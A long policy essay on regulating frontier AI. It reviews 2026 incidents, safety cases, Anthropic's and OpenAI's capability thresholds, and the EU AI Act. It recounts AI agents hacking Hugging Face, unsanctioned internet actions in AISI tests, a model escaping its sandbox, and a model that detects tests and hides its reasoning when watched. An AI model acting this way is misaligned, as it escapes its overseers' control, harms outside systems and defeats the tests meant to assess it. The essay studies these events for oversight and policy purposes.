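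The third case comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the government. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs with seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run with its filters against cyber misuse switched off. Scientific American reported that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they didn't break out of anything. AISI contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it, but the technical paper quoted by the programmer Simon Willison dates it from 25 to 28 July. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm to anyone. AISI is unsure how far the model recognised that the people it targeted were real.

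About 1 run in 12 went wrong at AISI, compared with 1 in 23,500 in Anthropic's review. The difference probably comes mostly from the conditions rather than from more dangerous models, since Mythos 5 appears in both and AISI's agents had an open connection from the start. A rate of bad behaviour is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also reports what the agents could reach.

### Harm before release

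The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had no customers. A law that required OpenAI to assess a model before selling it would have applied too late, or never if the company had kept the model for itself. To cover this case, a law has to require the assessment earlier, at the start of training or when staff first use the model.

The AISI case differs because GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market. But release rules mostly cover the version customers get, with its filters on, and AISI ran the model with some of them off. AISI also isn't a developer, so a law that binds only developers wouldn't have applied to its test. It would make more sense to apply the duty to anyone who gives a highly capable model tools and fewer safeguards than usual.

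The incidents also show how much outside investigators depend on the company. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's report traces the behaviour to more than two months before the breach, so the outsiders didn't investigate how it began. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for investigations that would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedy would work. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. No company is likely to volunteer for that after every incident, which is a good reason to require it by law.

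### Bad test design or an early warning

In many ways these were ordinary security failures. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were getting out of their test environments. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) describes gaps in the company's monitoring and governance. The models' task in the tests was to hack, and they did so too broadly. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". If that is the whole explanation, the remedy is to disconnect the test, watch it closely and respond to alarms, all of which is well known and fairly cheap.

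But better isolation would only have contained the agents. It would not have removed whatever led hundreds of them to work together against a target nobody had given them. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment, which means training a model to act as its developer intends, as of security. If the problem lies in the training, it stays with the model wherever it is deployed, and agents that book travel or maintain software can't be fully isolated because they need an internet connection. This seems the best argument for taking the incident seriously.

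Security expert Bruce Schneier calls this kind of conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators at OpenAI, gives her personal view that the attack was a major warning shot and may be the last. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gives no calculation for this forecast.

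The agents tried to get out because they were poorly aligned, and succeeded because security was poor. Neither failure shows that they had any aim beyond a good score, and cheating on a test is far from causing human extinction. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who doubt the more extreme scenarios, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that companies try a system on unimportant work before they trust it with anything critical. A model that badly misinterprets its instructions should fail at that stage. The July incident partly supports their argument, since people noticed the failure and changed their practice before anyone was hurt. But it also exposes a weakness, because the agents obtained access to Hugging Face themselves, without OpenAI ever deciding to give it to them.

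### A short safety case

The main requirement that people propose for the top of the scale is a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four kinds of argument that a developer could make. The simplest is that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe. Suppose a developer wants to run 1,200 agents inside the company and makes an argument of this kind:

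| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | These agents will not get out of their sealed environments |
| Argument | Getting out takes hacking skills that the model lacks |
| Evidence | Testers gave the model 300 chances to get out of a copy of the environment, and it failed every time |
| Weak point | 300 failures are too few for 1,200 agents, and the model may not have been trying |

If the chance of escape in each attempt is p, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)^300. For p = 1 percent, that is about 5 percent. So the test is good evidence that p is below about 1 percent, but not that p is much lower. If 1,200 agents each had a 1 percent chance of escape, 12 would escape on average. To show with the same confidence that the average is below about one, the developer would need about 3,600 failures in a row.

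The calculation also assumes that each agent works alone. In July the agents shared what they found, so one discovery could have helped hundreds of them.

More testing doesn't help if the model behaves differently during tests. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that outside testers found OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when they told it that someone was reading. OpenAI released Astra even though the testers said they couldn't determine whether it was safe.

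Once a model is good at hacking, its developer can no longer argue that it is unable to do harm. Each of the three remaining arguments depends more than the one before it on things that are hard to test. The developer can argue that its controls would contain the model, or that the model is trustworthy even though it could do harm. The fourth argument, which Clymer and colleagues reserve for much more powerful systems, relies on the judgement of other AI systems that have proved credible.

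*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to deployment "in a given context", so a safety case for an offline test does not justify letting the same agents work on the company's live systems.

### OpenAI's own rules for training

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says this documentation should ideally be a full safety case, but calls that an aspiration. OpenAI doubts that anyone can yet make a safety case for an AI model as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

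Several senior managers would review the case, and each could veto the run. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the managers in charge of a run would also answer for its safety in their performance reviews, and a run would pause automatically if nobody responded to a serious alert in time. Developers would keep records of the agents' actions that nobody could alter. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not the model's use by staff or customers.

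By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and again before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out. The company depends heavily on isolation at this stage because it can't yet fully rely on alignment.

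These are serious measures, and they apply before release, which is when the July incident happened. However, the people who can veto a run work for the company that wants the model. An internal veto may work well when the danger is obvious, but it is much less reliable in a close case when a competitor is about to release something better.

### Aguirre's tiers and ControlAI's licences

Physicist Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. His essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) sets out a scale under which the state makes these decisions. The scale rates an AI system on three qualities. A system is strong in autonomy if it can carry out complex tasks with little supervision, in generality if it can do many kinds of task, including some it wasn't trained for, and in intelligence if it matches human experts at what it does best.

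| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three qualities | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly a safety case |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Register with a national authority | Safety case that keeps the risk of major harm below a set level, independent audits and official approval |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | The authority approves a safety and security plan | A stricter safety case that also covers control of the system and a shutdown mechanism that nobody can remove |
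| RT-4 | More than 10^27 FLOP in training, or 10^20 FLOP a second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the limit |

AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is in RT-1 because it is expert at one thing but neither general nor autonomous. GPT-4 is also in RT-1 because it is general but, in Aguirre's view, weak in expertise and autonomy. OpenAI's research model would probably have been in RT-3, since it worked for days on its own and was good enough at hacking to break into another company. OpenAI would then have needed approval for its security plan before training began.

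Approval might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI evidently believed its isolation would hold, and an official reading the same plan could easily have agreed. The authority would need to send in its own attackers, as nuclear regulators do.

The top tier is simpler to enforce because a developer would know well in advance that a training run was going to exceed the limit and be prohibited. A hundred thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach that limit. Aguirre's capability-based tiers below the ban partly offset the usual weakness of a compute threshold, but they require someone to define "strong".

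ControlAI, another campaign group, proposes a licensing system in its plan *A Narrow Path* (2024). Developers would need a licence to train a model above a compute threshold, as would companies that operate large data centres or extend what an approved model can do. The select agent rules for pathogens are similar, since they make possession illegal without a certificate. Licensing puts the burden of proof on the developer, and the regulator's power to refuse or withdraw a licence is a strong sanction. However, the regulator may not be able to specify what a developer must show to get one.

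### Amodei's two essays

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He wants developers to slow down so that safety work can keep up, and proposes three steps: placing independent evaluators inside each company with access similar to an employee's, setting common limits on the pace of AI among companies in democratic countries, and trying to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, but an agreement between competitors to limit their pace could break US antitrust law. Holland & Knight consider the existing exemptions only partial protection, so the companies would probably need the government's help.

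Amodei published the second essay on 30 November, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes legislation that would require developers to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, which would close the gap before release. Government bodies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the embedded evaluators would become compulsory. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if a model reached a certain level of capability without matching safeguards.

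His most unusual proposal is a waiting period meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build the next generation of AI models. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after training ended, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. An agency could extend the period.

A waiting period has an advantage over a safety case because nobody has to know in advance which safeguard is good enough. It gives researchers time to study a model before the developer uses it to build the next one. But a developer could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps, none of them "significantly" more capable. The law would also have to distinguish improving a future model from ordinary programming at an AI company, which may be very hard.

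The delay would also be modest. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that a 60 to 90 day period would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by about 3.5 to 5 months. This is the median of a very uncertain model, which assumes that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

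Anthropic is testing a 14-day version that still lets it use a new model for safety and security research if it has confirmed that this is safe. It has also moved the start of its next large training run from November to January 2027, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). In Lifland's model, the later start delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

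In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi supports the principles but doubts they would bind an unwilling company. He thinks a developer could game a risk report, and that the evaluators already inside the companies don't have the full access Amodei promised. Those are fair criticisms of the voluntary version. A law could fix the access problem, but a regulator would still need a standard for rejecting a bad report.

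### Should the top tier be a stop?

That standard doesn't exist yet for loss of control. A nuclear regulator can specify the attacker that a vault must resist and then test the vault, but here the attacker would be a model that nobody has built, and it might be better at finding flaws than the barrier's designers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends safety cases but acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to make one for much more dangerous future systems.

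Some people conclude that the only adequate requirement is not to build such systems. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. In the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a ban on superintelligence, which usually means AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. A public statement organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025 called for prohibiting its development until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it.

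A ban on superintelligence has to apply before anyone has built it, so the trigger can't be superintelligence itself. Regulators would have to use something they can observe earlier, such as Aguirre's limit on compute, a cap on the computing power companies use for AI research, or a prohibition on AI that builds its successor without people. All of these would also stop some harmless work.

Amodei thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Zvi objects that Amodei never explains why he thinks AI can be built safely. The criticism is justified, because the whole disagreement depends on that belief.

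The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that everyone alive will die within decades anyway and that superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths, so never building it could also mean losing lives. About 60 million people die each year, out of a little over 8 billion. Even if superintelligence ended all death the day it arrived, delaying it by a year would save more lives than it lost if the delay cut the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Bostrom's argument is strong against a permanent ban, but fairly weak against a delay of a few years that researchers use well.

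Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying those early models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are much more informative, so a pause should leave researchers free to study them.

Another reply is that if only the most careful company stops, its less careful competitors will carry on. According to Zvi's *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, the blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause but opposes campaigns for companies and countries to stop on their own. He worries that if no global pause comes, such campaigns will have weakened the developers that take alignment most seriously. Zvi disagrees and thinks people who believe they may be helping to kill everyone should usually stop. Alexander's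 argument applies much less to a law, which would stop all American developers at once.

A US slowdown would not stop Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work so closely. A US slowdown would therefore slow China somewhat too, and limits on American companies' computing power or methods would reduce the US lead but probably not end it. The US could therefore pause for some months without a treaty. Lifland thinks the loss-of-control problem needs many years, which is longer than the US could pause alone without losing its lead.

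People who consider extinction very unlikely see a ban as giving up definite benefits to prevent a speculative harm. Less restrictive measures, such as risk assessment before training, outside investigators and offline testing, are worth having however likely extinction is, because the July attack damaged a real company's systems. The case for a prohibition is weaker, but it doesn't require certainty about extinction. If the developer of a system that could escape human control can't make a credible safety case, a regulator should refuse permission until it can, as it would for a reactor. In practice, this bans the system unless someone eventually provides the evidence.

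## Company capability thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI

Since 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI have applied safety rules to themselves that get stricter as their models become more capable. No regulator sets the thresholds, checks the tests or punishes a breach. The companies' frameworks are the closest thing to a real-world test of capability thresholds, because both companies have since built models that either reached a threshold or came so close that the company could not rule it out.

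### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted AI systems into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on biosafety levels. ASL-1 covered systems with no meaningful potential for catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time, which could give some dangerous information but little that a search engine would not provide. ASL-3 was for models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic left the details of ASL-4 for later.

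Each level required Anthropic to meet both a security standard, which dealt with theft of the model's weights, and a deployment standard, which dealt with misuse by people with access to the model. The levels were based on what Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, calls "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safety and security measures keep the risks acceptable.

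In October 2024 Anthropic revised the scheme so that "ASL" referred to a set of safeguards instead of a model. A model could then need strict protection in one area but not in another. Anthropic also stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and required evidence that a model was still well short of each threshold. A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own would now lead to more testing, but not automatically to stricter safeguards, because Anthropic had decided that the level of ability it first described didn't call for ASL-3.

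In May 2025, the demand for evidence led Anthropic to activate ASL-3 for its new model, Claude Opus 4. The threshold was the ability to give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to people with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic had no proof that the model was dangerous, but it could not rule out this ability, so it activated ASL-3 as a precaution. A threshold should trigger protections in this way when tests can't show that an ability is absent. The ASL-3 protections include filters, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and tighter security for the weights.

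### What happened to the pledge to pause

Anthropic had promised to reduce the risks of its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that pledge in its unconditional form. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

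| Ability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that neither use of the model nor theft of its weights makes a catastrophe by individuals or small teams significantly more likely |
| Helping expert teams make weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use; advise policymakers on detecting such threats | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security around RAND's SL4 |
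| Sabotage by AI systems that have wide access inside, for example, a major AI company | Publish the state of the models' abilities, the monitoring and the overall risk | A strong argument that the systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automating or dramatically speeding up the work of large research teams | Ambitious security research, full logs of AI development, tests of alignment, and reports with outside review | A strong argument that covers state-backed users, company insiders up to the chief executive, and the models themselves; again security around SL4 |

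Anthropic expects to meet the industry recommendation for known weapons and for sabotage, but it doesn't say the same about the more destructive weapons. For those, where its own analysis finds the greatest need for stronger safeguards, it guarantees only the type of protection it designed for a less dangerous ability, while advising the industry to adopt something much stronger.

The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. In the February version, this meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic will delay if it has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to follow. It must then wait until it can make a strong argument for safety or no longer has a significant lead. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model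 can make a strong argument for safety and Anthropic's own protections are worse.

If Anthropic trains a highly capable model and can't show that it is safe, its policy requires it to wait when the nearest competitor is a year behind, but only while that lead lasts. The policy doesn't require any delay if a careless competitor is one month behind. Leading US companies are often only a few months apart, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, so the remaining commitment to pause may rarely apply.

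### The reason and the criticism

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If one developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research on the newest models. Anthropic said this hadn't happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for. Its announcement, reposted by the website MarketNews, also said that the thresholds were less clear than expected, that regulation was moving slowly, and that a company could hardly meet the highest levels alone.

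At the same time, the company also stopped listing safeguards for future models in advance, because it found such lists too rigid. It now describes the argument that a developer should be able to make, which is close to a safety case. This is defensible when nobody knows which safeguards will work, but the collective action problem doesn't explain it, and outsiders will find an argument much harder to check than a list.

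In return, Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months on how dangerous its models are and whether their benefits justify the risk. It must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out are not hard commitments. Anthropic has met some of these goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that by 6 October 2026, almost three months early, the company had met its goal of developing an automated method that finds ways around its biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic itself judged whether it had met this goal.

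Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. If the company wants to go ahead mainly because competitors' models pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must also approve. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers, so not every revision has loosened the rules.

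Critics object most to the broken promise. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had relied on the earlier commitments when making important decisions. He reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode listed the withdrawal among reasons to doubt Anthropic. Calvin also complained that Anthropic had written a separate, weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on internal deployment. Amodei responded with his own list, which included delaying the Mythos model, filtering biological content aggressively and supporting export controls. Zvi agrees that Anthropic gave up a lot by making these decisions.

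Amodei's examples are good evidence that Anthropic will give up money for safety, but they don't replace the pledge, which was meant to let outsiders predict what Anthropic would do without trusting its judgement each time. In Anthropic's defence, a company that would keep going shouldn't promise to stop, and saying so openly is better than quietly ignoring the promise. The collective action problem is a good reason to want a law that binds every developer. It is a weaker excuse for having made the promise without conditions, because Anthropic could have foreseen in 2023 that the race would be close.

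### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The current version tracks capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High capability makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and a Critical one creates an unprecedented route to severe harm. The definitions below come from OpenAI's documents and from excerpts METR collected. A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

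| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help to create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, with the right equipment, completes the work on a threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Develops working remote attacks on zero-days in well-defended systems, or gives meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions | Finds and exploits zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal |
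| When safeguards must be in place | Misuse safeguards before release; security controls during development | During development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model |

A High model mostly increases the harm people can do, so apart from theft, the risk begins when outsiders get access. A model that can attack hardened systems without help, however, could do serious damage before any outsider has access. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) therefore lists both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself as dangers to control at this level.

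The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 suggests that Critical may be too late to begin development safeguards. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered a small share of the agents, only High. OpenAI has in effect conceded that these safeguards may need to begin earlier. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools for models of Sol's capability or above.

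### Astra reaches Critical

On 6 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development, and it announced this the next day. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the immediate steps: isolated test environments, stronger protection and encryption of the weights, monitoring wherever Astra worked as an agent, and a halt to any internal work with Astra that didn't meet the stricter controls. Like Anthropic in 2025, OpenAI acted before it had a definite result.

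OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model on 1 September, about seven months after releasing the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. If a regulator had started writing rules for the Critical tier at that earlier release and needed a year, it would have finished after Astra was on sale.

Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better than Sol on this test, and while working on it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by experts, Astra found a way to take over a computer when its browser opened a web page file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account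 full control. These trials are more convincing than the benchmark because nobody had the answers beforehand.

OpenAI then decided that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. In tests that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. But attackers can try again, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed about 36 percent of the time. OpenAI therefore also uses filters and monitoring, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities, with wider access for defenders planned through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

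To test whether Astra would act without authorisation, OpenAI gave it very hard or impossible hacking tasks and left the surrounding systems open to attack as bait. Sol went for the bait in 56 percent of tests that simulated the original benchmark, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but Astra can often tell that it is being tested, so it may have avoided the bait because it recognised it.

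OpenAI warned that the safeguards might stop ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

OpenAI followed its framework in each of these steps, but the framework sets no figure for how much risk may remain, so a refusal rate of 80 percent could have met the same requirement if OpenAI had thought it good enough. The company wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests and judged its own safeguards sufficient.

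### Training pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It also estimated that monitoring models adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run them. At that rate, a developer using 10,000 chips to run agents would need about 2,000 more to monitor them, which is a serious burden for a company short of chips.

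OpenAI says it paused in response to both the Hugging Face incident and the early results on Astra, so the threshold was not the only cause, and OpenAI might well have stopped after the incident alone. The halt to non-compliant work with Astra on 7 August is clearer evidence that the threshold influenced OpenAI's decisions, because Astra had played no part in the attack and OpenAI acted on the finding about its abilities.

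OpenAI later stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after a research model in training used a flaw in the network settings to get limited access to the internet on 20 September, IT之家 reported. This stop was unrelated to any threshold. OpenAI has since built a control that can cut off further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. In November OpenAI named it as an example of a model it was holding back to meet its safety standards. The High and Critical levels measure what a model can do, but the reported problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was how it tended to behave. Two models with the same abilities can behave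 very differently, so a law with tiers based only on capability would need a separate test of behaviour within each tier.

OpenAI said on 18 August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to cover training and deployment together. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, links this plan to Astra's approach to the Critical threshold. OpenAI appears not to have published a new version by late November. It has instead announced many of the new rules in separate posts, which is better than keeping them secret, but outsiders have to work out for themselves which commitments currently apply.

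### Twelve policies side by side

Other companies have similar documents, many of which followed a summit in Seoul in May 2024 where sixteen developers promised to publish one. METR, which proposed such policies in 2023, updated its comparison of twelve of them in December 2025. All twelve describe deployment safeguards and some form of accountability. Nine set capability thresholds, nine state conditions for halting a release, and eight state conditions for halting development. Only seven say that tests should try to bring out a model's full abilities, though weaker tests could make a model appear to be below a threshold it has crossed.

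The count of eight includes Anthropic's policy from before version 3.0, so it overstates how many companies would now stop regardless of their competitors. The policies also cover different risks. Google DeepMind's includes misalignment and harmful manipulation, while Meta's sets thresholds only for cyber, chemical and biological risks.

The companies set different thresholds for the same danger. For its High threshold in biology, OpenAI compares the help a model gives with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind looks for additional expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Microsoft rates a model High if it meaningfully helps someone of medium skill make a known weapon, or an expert make a new one. A model could therefore reach one company's threshold but not another's, and a law that only required developers to follow their own policies would enforce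 a different rule for each of them.

METR describes what the policies contain but doesn't grade them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, they published a score, the passages it was based on and suggestions for improvement.

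Of the twelve companies, Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54 percent, the score a company would get if it matched the best existing practice among the twelve on every criterion.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
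| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The biggest gap is in governance, and it is also the easiest to close, because appointing a risk officer or involving internal auditors doesn't require a scientific breakthrough. Yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like a pause, which makes it hard to establish later whether a company kept its commitments.

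The study scores companies on their documents rather than their conduct, so a careful company with a vague policy would do badly, and one that ignores a detailed policy would do well. It mainly checks whether a commitment is present rather than how good it is, and the scoring involves judgement. The criteria build on an earlier framework by Campos and others, and Campos is also an author of the study, so the companies lost marks for departing from one particular view of good risk management. The results also predate Anthropic's version 3.0 and OpenAI's response to the July attack. The comparison between companies is probably more reliable than the absolute figures, and Anthropic's 34 percent is not a measure of its safety relative to an airline.

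### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic was approaching another of its thresholds, the point at which AI dramatically speeds up AI research. The company redefined this threshold in July. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that progress must now be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and that automation must be a plausible cause of the increase.

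The February version measured the speed-up against progress from 2018 to 2024. If, for example, capability rose by an average of 10 points a year over that period and 15 points a year in its fastest sustained stretch, doubling the average would give a threshold of 20 points a year, while doubling the fastest rate would give 30. The new test may still be easier to apply, because Anthropic can measure the pace of progress more easily than it can guess what a model could do. But an outsider can't readily tell whether the company made the threshold clearer or just harder to reach.

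METR spent part of the autumn examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR found development was around twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but adds that those models had plausibly already crossed an early-warning threshold. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met that threshold.

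Readers can't settle this themselves because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could help other developers speed up. That is a reasonable concern, and METR was free to state its overall conclusions about risk. A regulator with confidential access could check the evidence without publishing it. For now, a few organisations do this work. METR also helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and it is one of four groups in a trial that places outside assessors within OpenAI, as OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes.

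If Anthropic crosses the threshold, its February policy mainly commits it to pursuing the relevant goals in its Roadmap. It would have to delay only in the two situations that depend on competitors. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written article that relays the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic had activated part of the policy by 19 November.

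Eleven days later, when Anthropic announced the delay to its next large training run, it was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had fixed over 18,000 security issues, according to Mathur. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in general releases, which is a different measure because a company can keep training models without releasing them. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, but it is unclear whether the threshold did.

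These frameworks are more than publicity. OpenAI halted work on its most important model because of a threshold it had written well before any model came near it, and Anthropic added costly protections to a flagship product without proof that it needed them. But Anthropic withdrew the promise that could have set it back the most. Its board approves changes to the policy after consulting the trust, and no outside authority can block them. A law could let developers draft their own thresholds, since they know their models best, but require a regulator's consent before they weaken one. It could also keep the old threshold in force for any model already in training, so that a developer couldn't weaken it just as a model was about to reach it.

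## The European Union's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act turns part of what Anthropic and OpenAI do voluntarily into a legal duty. Developers of the most capable models must assess severe risks and reduce them, and since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine those that don't. Developers still write their own thresholds, mostly in a format set out in a voluntary Code of Practice.

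### General-purpose models and systemic risk

The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video. The developer of such a model must write technical documentation, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

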